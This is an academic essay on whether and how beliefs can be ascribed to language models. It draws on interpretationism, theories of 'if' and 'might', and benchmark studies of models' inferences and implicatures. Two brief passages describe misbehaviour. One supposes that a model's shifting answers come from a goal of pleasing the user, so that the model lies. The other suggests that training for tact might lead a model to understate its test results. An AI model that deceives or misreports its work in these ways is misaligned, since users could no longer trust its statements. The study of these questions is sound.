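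This treatment is harder to apply to the drawing, because its parts had no earlier names. A bibliotechnist could say that "the tower on the left" refers to the tower through words with inherited meanings, and that "Bob" then gets its reference from that phrase, much as "it" would. On Kripke's theory, a name can begin this way only if somebody intends it to. Lederman and Mahowald mention several attempts to do without that requirement. If one of them succeeds, the drawing no longer supports ascribing intentions to the model.

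An interpreter also can't be sure whom the model had in mind, if anyone. Much of the description fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. The rules of the game kept the model from writing down its choice. To test whether it had made one, an interpreter could make many copies of the conversation, lift the ban on revealing the answer, and ask each copy who Starlight is. If nearly every copy names Robespierre, the hypothesis that the model meant him has made a successful prediction. If the copies divide between the two men, the model had probably not settled on either when it produced the name, though its original answer would look the same either way.

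An interpretationist can accept all this, since her case depends on how well beliefs explain a model's behaviour in general. The strength of that case depends on which rival explanation beliefs are compared with. Predicting behaviour from the model's internal numbers is too slow to be practical. But "it writes what a well-informed author would probably write next" is quick to apply, and it often yields the same predictions as "it believes what a well-informed author believes". To show that the model has beliefs, she would have to find cases where the two hypotheses make different predictions and the belief hypothesis does better.

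An example from Lederman and Mahowald shows how hard it can be to tell belief from storytelling. Suppose the model adds, without any evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. They point out that ascribing this as a belief could still be useful, because it lets us predict that the model will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But a novelist who invented a Harvard professor would also put her office in Cambridge, without believing that she exists. Whether we take the model to be stating a belief or telling a story, we interpret its words the same way and, so far, make the same predictions. The two hypotheses differ over whether the model is sincere. Lederman and Mahowald say that wild inconsistency about Lu would count against the belief, but consistency alone would not show that the model believes what it says, because a careful storyteller would be consistent too.

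One alternative to belief is what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating a proposition as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer, for example, may accept her client's innocence for the length of a trial. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, note that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. They conclude that to tell the two apart, one must observe behavior across many contexts while varying both the evidence and the stakes. In Lu's case, an interpreter could ask the model to help post a valuable parcel to her. A model that had only gone along with the Harvard detail might ask for her address, whereas a model that believed it should be readier to send the parcel to Harvard.

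### From names to actions

Later work relies less on reference and more on what systems do. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) ascribe attitudes to a system when the hypothesis that it is a rational agent with those attitudes predicts its actions well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies a similar test, taken from Davidson and Dennett, to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. One such agent planned a Valentine's Day party and held many conversations over the day. Without the goal of holding a party, little unifies these conversations or explains why the party gradually took shape. The evidence for a desire that explains a whole day of actions is stronger than the evidence for an intention behind a single name.

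Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether models' dispositions to act are robust enough for this sort of explanation. On their account of interpretationism, a system desires the goals its actions promote, and believes whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Against the objection that a model only produces text, they argue that some models already control robot arms, and that a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires.

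Goldstein and Levinstein also cite an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. An older version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played as responder. GPT-4's offers did not change, but it asked for less as responder after a turn as proposer. They take such behaviour to suggest that the models can apply game theory. This is weak evidence, since numbers from an earlier round could also influence a player with no strategy.

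Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write and test code across many files, and change course when a plan fails. We naturally describe such an agent as believing things about the code, wanting to meet the user's specification and intending to follow its current plan. Goldstein and Levinstein list three complications. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt, with no clear order of priority. The first does not seem serious, because employees also adopt goals set by others. The second is coming to apply to fewer agents as developers let them keep notes between sessions. The third matters most to an interpreter, because she cannot ascribe a single set of desires to a system with no settled priorities.

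Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. If a model's behaviour changes with the wording of a question, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. One of their two replies is that each session creates a separate agent. An agent playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent wrote yesterday, and each is predictable when considered separately. This explains differences between sessions. But an agent's beliefs also depend on how it would have answered if the user had worded the next question differently. If a trivial rewording would have reversed the answer, there is instability within a single session, even though the user sees only one answer.

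Their other reply is that the behaviour may come from a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The model would then have settled beliefs but not always state them, and its shifting answers would be evidence of lying. An interpreter who adopts this theory can still ascribe beliefs to the model, but she can no longer assume that it is sincere, so she can't read its beliefs off what it asserts. She also needs to say when the model will lie, or her theory will fit any answer. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the existing data as inconclusive and ask for more experiments, for instance in games, on how far behaviour changes with the prompt.

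### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers separates whether belief ascriptions are useful from whether they are literally true. He describes the things we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if interpreting it as having that belief helps to make sense of and predict its behaviour in a wide range of cases. This is the interpretationist test for belief, but Chalmers leaves open whether passing it is enough for a real belief. An interpretationist will say that it is, while a representationalist can still speak of quasi-beliefs and wait for evidence about the system's internal workings.

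He also argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. This addresses part of the instability problem, because two threads can hold different quasi-beliefs without any one agent contradicting itself. Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply works in a similar way. Rewordings remain a difficulty, because a thread whose next answer depends on trivial wording is hard to interpret even as a quasi-believer. Calling the states quasi-beliefs also doesn't determine which one to ascribe when two theories fit equally well.

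Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the test is too easy to pass. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' remarks back into questions, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about them. To Congdon, the difference between ELIZA and a modern model does not feel like one of degree. Lederman and Mahowald have an answer on behalf of interpretationism. Someone who chatted with ELIZA for an hour might sincerely think beliefs and desires best explained its replies, but they would be wrong, because the hypothesis that ELIZA looks up stock responses is more accurate. That hypothesis is also more powerful, since it predicts the program's characteristic mistakes as well.

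### Chess computers and robot vacuums

DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, thinks interpretationism still ascribes too much. It lets us say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, and that a robot vacuum wants to find the dust in a flat. These accounts are coherent and may predict behaviour well, but DeVita argues they need not describe anything real in the machine. Words such as "believe" and "want" carry assumptions about brains and living creatures, and applying them to machines invites people to assume that machines have the rest of a psychology too. He thinks the term "quasi-belief" is no better, because it keeps the psychological word but removes its content.

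Interpretationists mean their view to cover simple systems, such as the thermostats Dennett discussed, and Lederman and Mahowald point out that many theories imply that spiders and fish have beliefs. Interpretationism does not require the inner states DeVita has in mind, so he assumes the view is false when he complains that they are missing. His worry about misleading the public does not depend on that assumption, because people can hear "the model believes it" as a claim about consciousness however carefully a philosopher has defined the words.

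Interpretationism also does not have to ascribe a desire wherever somebody can tell a story about one. The description "It covers the floor in rows and returns to its dock when the battery runs low" would predict a simple robot vacuum's behaviour as easily as talk of wanting, and more accurately. Deep Blue is a harder case, because its opponent could not hope to calculate its next move from the program and would do better to ask which move would help it win. But explaining its behaviour by a desire to win works only in chess, and Lederman and Mahowald count a wide range of application in an explanation's favour. They do not say how wide the range must be, and Goldstein and Lederman's "well enough" does not settle this either. Language models have a much wider range than Deep Blue, though their behaviour may be less consistent within it.

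DeVita proposes describing machines in neutral terms. In what he calls a B-state, a query leads a system to search its stored information and produce an output with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. A system asked about the colour of the sky might answer "I believe that the sky is blue" and assign that answer a higher degree of certainty than the alternatives. The theory avoids the word "belief", but it assumes that the output means that the sky is blue and that the system is using the sentence to report its estimate. An interpreter would still have to establish both from how the system uses its words.

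## Conditionals and modals: what a model's inferences show about its meanings

To know what someone believes when she says "If it rains, the match is off", an interpreter has to know what she means by "if". Watching what prompts the word won't help much, as it would with "rabbit", so the interpreter relies on the inferences the speaker accepts and rejects. Stalnaker (1975), in *Indicative Conditionals*, begins with a pair that is hard to reconcile:

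- The direct argument: the butler or the gardener did it, so if the butler did not, the gardener did.
- The absurd argument: the butler did it, so if he did not, the gardener did.

People accept the direct argument and reject the absurd one. But the absurd argument's premise, "The butler did it", entails the direct argument's premise, "The butler or the gardener did it", and the two arguments share a conclusion. So if the direct argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion is true whenever its premise is, the absurd argument is valid too.

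### Two theories of "if"

Grice accepted both arguments as valid. On his theory "if" is the material conditional, so "If A, then B" is true unless A is true and B is false. "If the butler did not do it, the gardener did" is therefore true in exactly the same cases as "The butler or the gardener did it". The philosopher Fabrizio Cariani gives a short proof that this analysis follows if the direct argument is valid. On Grice's account, people reject the absurd argument because its conclusion, though true, has a misleading implicature. If someone who knows that the butler did it says only that the gardener did it if the butler did not, she gives less information than she has, and her hearer will conclude that she does not know who did it.

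Stalnaker gave "if" a stronger meaning and used pragmatics to explain why the direct argument seems valid. On his theory, "If A, then B" is true if B holds in the possible situation that is most like the actual one and in which A is true. The premise of the direct argument does not guarantee this. If the butler did it, the premise is true, but in the most similar situation in which he did not, the culprit might be the cook. The argument persuades us because of how people use its sentences:

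1. It is appropriate to say "The butler or the gardener did it" only if each of them might have done it without the other. So it is still possible that the gardener did it and the butler did not.
2. Hearers who accept the remark rule out every possibility in which neither did it.
3. With an ordinary "if", speakers consider only possibilities that are still open, provided that A is true in some of them.
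4. In every open possibility in which the butler is innocent, the gardener did it. Anyone who accepts the premise is therefore committed to the conclusion.

Stalnaker calls this a reasonable inference. In every context where someone could appropriately assert the premise, anyone who accepts it is committed to the conclusion, although the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The absurd argument is not reasonable in this sense. Once everyone accepts that the butler did it, no possibility in which he did not remains open, so "if he did not" is out of place. English speakers would switch to "if he hadn't", and the premise gives no reason to think that the gardener would have done it instead.

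### What someone who says "if" believes

On the material theory, a person who says "If A, then B" believes only that A is not true without B. On Stalnaker's theory, she believes that B is true in the nearest situation in which A is true. An interpreter cannot tell from the assertion alone which belief she has because, as Stalnaker shows, in any context where she could appropriately assert either "If A, then B" or "Not A or B", she accepts both or neither.

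Denials of conditionals provide better evidence. Stalnaker imagines knowing that he is innocent but having no idea whether the butler is. He can confidently deny "If the butler didn't do it, I did." If this were a material conditional, his denial would mean that neither he nor the butler did it, and an interpreter would have to credit him with believing that the butler is innocent. A defender of Grice can reply that Stalnaker is objecting to asserting the conditional, not calling it false.

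Theories of conditionals also differ on how confident a speaker should be in a conditional. Suppose a detective has a credence of 0.90 that the butler did it, 0.09 that the cook did and 0.01 that the gardener did. On the material theory, her credence that the gardener did it if the butler did not should be 0.91, since the conditional is true if either man is guilty. But she would say that the cook is the more likely culprit if the butler is innocent. Many philosophers measure confidence in a conditional by considering only the cases in which the "if" part is true, which here gives 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1. So on the material theory she should be highly confident of a conditional she rejects, while on rival theories she can reject it because she thinks it is probably false.

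In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) add an example in which "if" occurs inside a larger sentence. If "if" were the material conditional, "No student will fail if she studies hard" would entail that every student will study hard. This is hard to explain away as an implicature, because implicatures normally arise from whole assertions. Holliday et al. report that philosophers, linguists and logicians almost universally reject the material analysis, but *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) argues that the analysis's apparent absurdities come from misreading sentences that express lawlike regularities. An interpreter who combines evidence from assertions, denials and bets in this way has to assume that the speaker means the same thing by "if" each time.

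### Tests on models in 2024

Holliday and colleagues tested whether 29 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, could tell good inferences from bad ones involving "if", "might" and "must". In a typical question, the model was told that if Mary was at the wedding then Sue was too, and that Sue was not there. The model then had to judge whether we can infer that Mary was not there. In the basic test it had to answer with only yes or no.

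For each pattern of inference, the researchers used twenty such questions and another twenty with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", so that models could not rely on facts about the world. They also reversed the order of premises and tried each question at two temperatures. To check whether the word "infer" mattered, they replaced it with "deduce", "conclude" and similar expressions in the questions for one fallacy. The rates at which models answered yes under the different wordings had correlations above 0.9. Asking whether the form of argument was logically valid made more difference, as some models then accepted fewer fallacies, but some also accepted fewer valid inferences.

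The models scored between 45.3 per cent (Code Llama 13B) and 89.5 per cent (Llama 3.1 405B) on the patterns whose validity or invalidity is uncontroversial, where guessing would score 50 per cent. One version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.2 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.3 per cent. Many models did better when told to reason step by step, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 74.0 to 89.8 per cent. Holliday and colleagues compared the models' answers with expert judgements from the literature and did not test human participants, so their results do not show how often ordinary people would make the same mistakes.

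The models largely agreed with the experts in rejecting inferences that would be valid on a material-conditional reading of "if". One example is the inference from "If the match is struck, it will light" to "If the match is struck and has been soaked in water, it will light". Holliday and colleagues conclude that models, like people, do not use the material conditional. A follower of Grice could again explain the rejections as implicature, but she would need evidence that the models follow Grice's maxims.

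The models had more trouble with modals. Almost all of them accepted inferences that combine two separate possibilities into one, such as the inference from "The envelope might be upstairs" and "The envelope might be under a bed" to the conclusion that it might be both. Holliday and colleagues show that this form is invalid, since keys that might be upstairs and might be downstairs cannot be assumed to be possibly in both places. Taken at face value, a model that accepted every inference of this form would be committed to believing that keys can be in two places at once. The principle of charity favours a less drastic explanation, such as a mistake about how "might" combines with "and".

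Some models also gave answers that were inconsistent with each other. Consider two arguments that start from the premise that if Mary was at the wedding, then Sue must have been:

- The "must" argument adds that it is not the case that Sue must have been there, and concludes that Mary was not there.
- The "might" argument adds that Sue might not have been there, and draws the same conclusion.

The "might" and "must" arguments both look like an ordinary valid argument from "If A, then B" and "not B" to "not A", but an example shows why experts doubt them. Suppose that if Fido isn't inside, he must be outside. He might be inside, so it is not the case that he must be outside. But it does not follow that he is inside. Several models rejected the "might" argument and accepted the "must" argument, while also accepting that "might not" entails "not must". These answers cannot all be right. If "might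 not" entails "not must", then the premises of the "must" argument are true whenever those of the "might" argument are. A model that accepts the "must" argument is therefore committed to accepting the "might" argument.

Holliday and colleagues found the same inconsistency with "either Fido is inside or he must be in the garden", even in GPT-4 models that had reasoned step by step. To test whether this happened because each question came in a fresh conversation, they asked leading models all three related questions in a single conversation. The answers were still often inconsistent, and the frequency of inconsistency depended heavily on the order of the questions.

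### What newer tests add

Later studies have tested some of these models' successors on related inferences. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, tested in late 2025, with 313 people in four languages. In one story, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and Paul has not mowed it. When asked whether he got the money, people usually said no, which means they took "if" to convey "only if". In another story, Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, and John is not hungry. 57 per cent of people's answers were that there is pizza, since John's appetite does not affect what is in the oven.

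Eight models treated both sentences as "if and only if". Llama 3.3, for instance, gave the expected answer 97 per cent of the time for sentences like the one about the lawn, but only 17 per cent of the time for those like the one about the pizza. This looks like a stable practice that differs from the human one. If such a model used "if" the same way in its own assertions, an interpreter who read its output "If it rains, the match is off" should also credit it with believing that the match will go ahead if it stays dry.

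Another twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, drew neither conclusion. Morosi and colleagues say that these models follow the truth table of the material conditional. The evidence does not establish this, because the answers also fit Stalnaker's theory, on which Mary's promise likewise leaves open what happens if Paul doesn't mow the lawn. The experiment did not include the denials or judgements of confidence that would help to distinguish the two theories.

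*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 14,320 short questions about "probably", "might" and "must", with extended reasoning turned off where possible. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was yes and its accuracy on those whose correct answer was no, so a model that always answered yes would get zero. Only nine models scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

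The answers of some small models are strong evidence that they attach no settled meaning to words like "probably". When the questions contained no negation, Qwen3 0.6B answered yes to nearly all the valid inferences and to 97 per cent of the invalid ones. These answers give no evidence that it distinguishes the meaning of "probably" from that of "certainly".

The results for stronger models are harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 scored 57 per cent, but on questions without negation it correctly judged 89 per cent of valid inferences and 87 per cent of invalid ones. Its low score comes from negated questions about invalid inferences, and the answer key for some of these is debatable. One item states that Savir might be at a party and asks whether it is false that he will probably be there. Hasan and colleagues count yes as correct because "might" does not entail "probably". But the premise does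 not show that his presence is improbable either, so a careful reasoner could decline to call the claim false.

The phrasing of negation also had a large effect. Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5 per cent of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 17.5 per cent of the time when the question used "not correct" or "not valid" instead. A merely confused model should score about 50 per cent, so the lower score means that Sonnet 4.6 regularly gave the opposite of the expected answer, as it would if it took "Is it not correct that he will come?" to mean "Surely he will come?". English speakers often use the question in that sense, and Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity.

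The content of the premises can also explain why a model's inferences seem unstable. "Savir will probably come" and "Ashwin will probably come" do not entail that both will probably come. If each has an independent 0.6 chance of coming, the chance of both is 0.36. Sonnet 4.6 rejected inferences of this form 96.5 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 56.5 per cent when the premises were that Savir would probably attend an event and would probably give a presentation. Hasan and colleagues rightly treat the two versions as logically the same. But people who give a presentation at an event usually attend it, so the conclusion is much more plausible in the second version, and some of the difference may reflect a belief about presentations. Opus 4.7 rejected both versions almost every time.

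A model can give consistent answers when a question is repeated but different answers when the prompt changes. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2025), in *If Probable, Then Acceptable?*, had four Llama and Qwen models rate 144 conditionals, including odd ones such as "If Mark is wearing socks, then his TV will be working". Each model rated each sentence five times and gave similar ratings. People's ratings depended both on how probable the second part was given the first and on whether the first was relevant to it. Relevance had no clear effect on the larger Llama model's ratings with a plain prompt, but it did after three worked examples. The examples may have revealed a standard the model already had or given it a new one.

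### When is an answer an error?

Suppose a model has accepted the "must" argument, rejected the "might" argument, and accepted that "might not" entails "not must". It now says "It is not the case that Sue must have been at the wedding." What does it believe about Sue?

Perhaps the model means by "must" what English speakers mean, and accepted the "must" argument by mistake. Then, if it is sincere, it believes that Sue may have stayed away. Holliday and colleagues suggest that models make such mistakes because they overgeneralise from simple arguments to others that look like them. The "must" argument, unlike the "might" argument, contains "not" in the same place as the ordinary valid argument.

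Alternatively, the model may use "It is not the case that Sue must have been there" to express the belief that Sue was not there. The "must" argument is then valid in its language, the "might" argument is not, and both its verdicts are correct. But on this interpretation the model made a different mistake when it accepted that "might not" entails "not must", because Sue's possible absence does not entail her actual absence. An interpreter could avoid ascribing either mistake by supposing that the meaning changes from one question to the next, but she would need an independent reason to think so, because otherwise she could make any set of answers consistent.

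The remaining possibility is that the model has no settled meaning for "must" in such sentences. Its answers then depend on wording and order, and neither of the two beliefs about Sue is more correct to ascribe than the other.

Anyone who calls an answer an error already prefers the first of these explanations, or something like it. If a clerk who adds up hundreds of bills correctly writes that 7 + 5 = 13, her other sums show that she was adding, so 13 is wrong by her own standard. If her answers followed no pattern, there would be no operation she was trying to perform and getting wrong. Similarly, a model can misuse its own "must" only if enough of its other answers establish what it means by the word. An answer key does not establish this, because it is based on the meanings that English speakers give the words. It can show that an answer is wrong in English, but an interpreter who has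 not yet worked out what the model means cannot assume that the model uses those words as English speakers do.

### Slips and people's mistakes

People also make many logical mistakes, and nobody concludes that they mean nothing by "if". *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) reports that models scored higher than people on the same set of logical questions, and that both did better on the same forms of argument. So a high error rate alone cannot show that a speaker lacks a practice of using such words. The study also found biases in the models that were not significant in people, such as a tendency to answer no to questions about what is necessary.

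Some human mistakes make sense once we know how people use the words. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this inference among models' errors: if you want to drive a car, you must hold a licence; you do not want to drive a car; therefore, a licence is not obligatory. The inference is invalid, but it would be valid if "if" meant "if and only if", which is how people usually understand a promise like "I'll pay you if you mow the lawn". An interpreter can test whether a speaker means this by checking whether she also infers that anyone who must hold a licence wants to drive a car, and whether she finds it contradictory to add that motorcyclists need one too.

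Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the question's wording. It also points out that human participants often get instructions and practice trials that models do not. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the distinction to questions about the letters in "strawberry". A model that receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens has no direct access to its spelling, so a wrong answer is weak evidence about its ability to reason.

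The distinction is only useful to an interpreter if she can say what would count against a hidden competence. Otherwise she could explain away every wrong answer. Further questions can provide such evidence:

| What the interpreter does | Slips | A different meaning | No settled meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the question | Most answers stay the same | Most answers stay the same | Answers often change |
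| Asks about related inferences | Most answers fit the usual meaning | Most answers fit one unusual meaning | No single meaning fits |
| Makes the task longer | Errors become more common | The unusual answers remain, even in short tasks | Answers vary even in short tasks |
| Asks the speaker to check her answer | She withdraws it and gives a reason | She defends it | Her reply depends on how the request is phrased |

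Some recent results look like slips. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what, with each problem in two equivalent wordings. GPT-4.1 gave both versions the same verdict 97.5 per cent of the time for chains of length 4, but only 67.3 per cent of the time at length 1,024. Its average accuracy on the long chains was 73.1 per cent, but it got both versions right only 56.8 per cent of the time, so accuracy alone would have overstated its consistency. Its agreement on short chains is good evidence that it has a settled use for "in front of" and "behind", and a person would also lose track in a chain of a thousand.

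*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, a 2026 study of models' proofs, found another sign that models' errors are slips. When shown the logical errors in their own proofs, the models identified every one, gave suitable counterexamples and rated most of the errors as trivial. This supports the slip explanation if the models do not also reject correct steps when asked to look for mistakes.

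The inconsistent answers about "must" and "might" fit that pattern less well. The arguments are only two sentences long, and step-by-step reasoning did not remove the inconsistency from the GPT-4 models. An interpreter could still ascribe beliefs to one of those models from its simpler conditionals, where its answers were mostly correct and changed little with the wording. If the model outputs "If the server is down, the backup is running", she can credit it with a belief about the backup, assuming that it is sincere. But if the output is "It is not the case that the backup must be running", she should ask several differently worded questions before deciding whether the model believes that the backup is off or only that it may be off.

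## Implicatures: whether models have a stable practice of their own

Suppose a model has run a set of software tests and reports, "Some of the tests passed." As with the teacher's remark about the exam, an interpreter can infer that the model believes others failed, but only if the model rarely says "some" when it knows that all passed.

A model could recognise what other people imply without regularly implying the same things itself. For example, a logic lecturer may understand that a colleague who says "Some of the students passed" means that others failed, but use "some" in her own lectures to mean "at least one, and possibly all". An interpreter who assumed that she also implies "not all" would get her beliefs wrong. Interpreting a model therefore requires evidence about what it implies in its own statements, but most experiments test how it understands other people's.

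### Recognising and revising implicatures

Early results depended heavily on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ruis and colleagues (2023), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, found that the kind of fine-tuning mattered for how well models worked out implicatures. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 did about as well as the average person, as Pan and Bergen (2025) note in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*

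Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 271 implicatures, each paired with a remark that cancels it. In one item, a speaker in a recorded phone call says that some places "really nail them for tax", which suggests that not all do. The cancelling remark is "I think they all do that now." Other items come from newspaper articles, short dialogues that earlier researchers constructed, and longer exchanges in the phone recordings. Two linguists judged a first batch and agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether an implicature was plausible. One of them then checked the rest, and the researchers replaced or dropped the items that failed.

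For the human comparison, 90 people rated how likely each implied belief was, from 1 to 7, with or without the cancelling remark. The models had to say whether the suggested interpretation was true or false. A model counted as recognising an implicature if it gave "true" a higher probability than "false", and as revising the belief if the cancelling remark lowered the probability of "true". The table compares people with GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models in the study, with its reasoning turned on.

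| Source of the implicature | Items | Recognised: people | Recognised: GPT-5.4 | Recognised and revised: people | Recognised and revised: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" in telephone conversations | 46 | 100% | 83% | 100% | 80% |
| Newspaper articles | 31 | 90% | 84% | 90% | 81% |
| Constructed dialogues | 144 | 91% | 81% | 90% | 76% |
| Exchanges in telephone conversations | 50 | 78% | 44% | 72% | 34% |

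The recognition scores are hard to interpret because the correct answer was always "true", so a general bias towards or against that answer would raise or lower a model's score. The smallest Qwen 3 model never preferred "true" and scored zero on all four kinds of item. The slightly larger Qwen 3 4B matched people's 78 per cent on the telephone exchanges, far ahead of GPT-5.4, but this may only reflect a stronger bias towards "true". The human scores also use a different standard, since people counted as recognising an implicature if they rated it above their own average. Half the items they rated came with cancelling remarks, which lowered that average.

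In a control experiment, the researchers removed the original remark and asked models about the interpretation alone. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted every one of the "some but not all" interpretations. GPT-5.4 accepted 96 per cent of them, more than when the remark was included. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the link between "some" and "not all". A simpler explanation is that these interpretations are plausible even without the remark, since few things are true of all places. Either way, a high score on these items does not show that the model used the speaker's choice of word.

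The revision results are better evidence, because they come from comparing a model's answers before and after the cancelling remark. GPT-5.4 recognised 38 "some" implicatures and revised 37 of them. On the telephone exchanges it recognised only 22 of the 50 and revised 17 of those, while people recognised 39 and revised 36. Much of its shortfall therefore comes from not drawing the inference in the first place. The study concludes that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them, since GPT-5.4 kept its verdict after an irrelevant remark 96 per cent of the time. But a verdict counted as maintained if the same answer remained more probable, so a model could score well by always giving the same answer. The smallest Qwen 3 model scored 100 per cent on this measure.

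### Inferring what a speaker has in mind

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a party game to test models as both listeners and speakers. The speaker sees a target number on a scale from 0 to 100 between two opposites and gives a short clue, and the listener guesses the number. For a target of 70 on a scale from hot to cold, one person gave the clue "Early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76. Across 100 such problems, the best models guessed almost as accurately as people, and their guesses had a correlation above 0.9 with the human averages. This test is harder to pass by agreeing with everything, because the listener has to supply a number. However, each model's guesses clustered more tightly than people's did, so the models reproduced the typical human interpretation better than the range of interpretations.

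Pan and Bergen tested inferences about speakers' beliefs directly. If Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", listeners tend to conclude that Paul himself thinks Julian does. They conclude this less readily if he asks whether John "thinks" so, and more readily if they have read that Julian is Cuban rather than German. Pan and Bergen had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rate how certain Paul was, then compared these ratings with people's and with the predictions of a Bayesian extension of the Rational Speech Act model.

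For "know" and "think", the Bayesian model fitted the human ratings best. Adding its predictions to those of any of the three GPT models improved the fit, but adding the GPT models' predictions to the Bayesian model's did not. Pan and Bergen suggest that inferring other people's beliefs may require explicit representations of belief, which the Bayesian model has and language models, in their view, lack. The evidence for this is limited. Researchers had already set the Bayesian model's parameters using human ratings of sentences with these two verbs, and GPT-4 came closer than the Bayesian model to the human ratings for "know". All three language models are also several generations old.

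Another of their results matters more for belief ascription. When they asked whether Paul "believes" that Julian dances salsa, instead of whether he is "certain", GPT-4's ratings followed the background facts more closely but no longer varied with the verb as people's did. Some change is reasonable because believing is weaker than being certain, but that doesn't explain why the choice between "know" and "think" should stop mattering.

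### From knowing a practice to following it

These experiments are evidence that the stronger models know a good deal about what English speakers imply. That knowledge is useful to a model whatever its own habits are, as it is to the logic lecturer. But an interpreter needs to know how often the model itself says "some" when it has the information that "all" is true, and she can't infer that rate from the model's knowledge of what English speakers imply.

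One reason to expect the model to follow the practice it knows is that it learned to write by predicting human text, and people rarely write "some" when they know that "all" is true and relevant. But later training rewards qualities such as caution and tact, which could lead a model to write "some of the tests passed" when it has no reason to doubt that all did. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) found that, on other pragmatic tasks, many models judged sentences better than they produced them. An interpreter therefore has to look at what models say, not only at how they judge sentences.

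### What models choose to say

The closest evidence comes from *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Montero, Moskvina and colleagues, 2025), in which 240 people and five models saw images of 100 black squares and white circles in varying proportions. Participants completed a sentence about the squares with "a few", "some", "many" or "most", or their counterparts in five other languages. They also estimated the proportion of squares, which helped the researchers separate mistakes about the picture from differences in how participants used the words.

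People most often chose "most" when they thought that over 90 per cent of the objects were squares. The two reasoning models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, most often chose it when their estimate was between 51 and 70 per cent. If o4-mini regularly uses "most" this way, an interpreter should take its sentence "Most of the objects are squares" to express a belief that a modest majority are squares, whereas the same sentence from a person might suggest a belief that nearly all are. GPT-4o, a model without extended reasoning, was harder to interpret because it used "most" for almost every proportion, including many below half, where the sentence would be false.

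The models' usage also varied between languages. GLM-4.6V mainly used the equivalents of "a few" and "most" in Greek, and of "some" and "most" in Catalan. This variation is compatible with a stable practice, since a bilingual person may also divide quantities differently in two languages. Some human Catalan speakers consistently used one word for the smaller amount and others consistently used another, so an interpreter would need to learn each person's habit but could then rely on it. To test whether a model is equally consistent, researchers would have to reword the question, but this experiment kept the wording fixed within each language.

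*VAQUUM* (2025) measured the probability that models assigned to statements with words such as "few", "some" and "many" as descriptions of a picture. Most models' preferences followed trends in human judgements when the prompt asked how the model would describe the amount of some object, but not when it asked only how the model would describe the image. This could be a sign of instability, but the two prompts also ask for different things, and people choose their words to suit the question. A fairer test would change the wording of the prompt while still asking about the amount.

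None of this shows how often a model says "some" when it could have said "all". Montero and colleagues did not offer "all" as an option. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024), an older experiment, included pictures in which every object was an animal, which speakers generally describe using "all". The model BLIP-2 did relatively well on these pictures, while LLaVA did better with intermediate proportions. The researchers suspected that models might favour certain words whatever the picture showed. But all the models struggled to count the animals, so a wrong word could reflect a mistaken belief about the picture instead of an unusual way of speaking.

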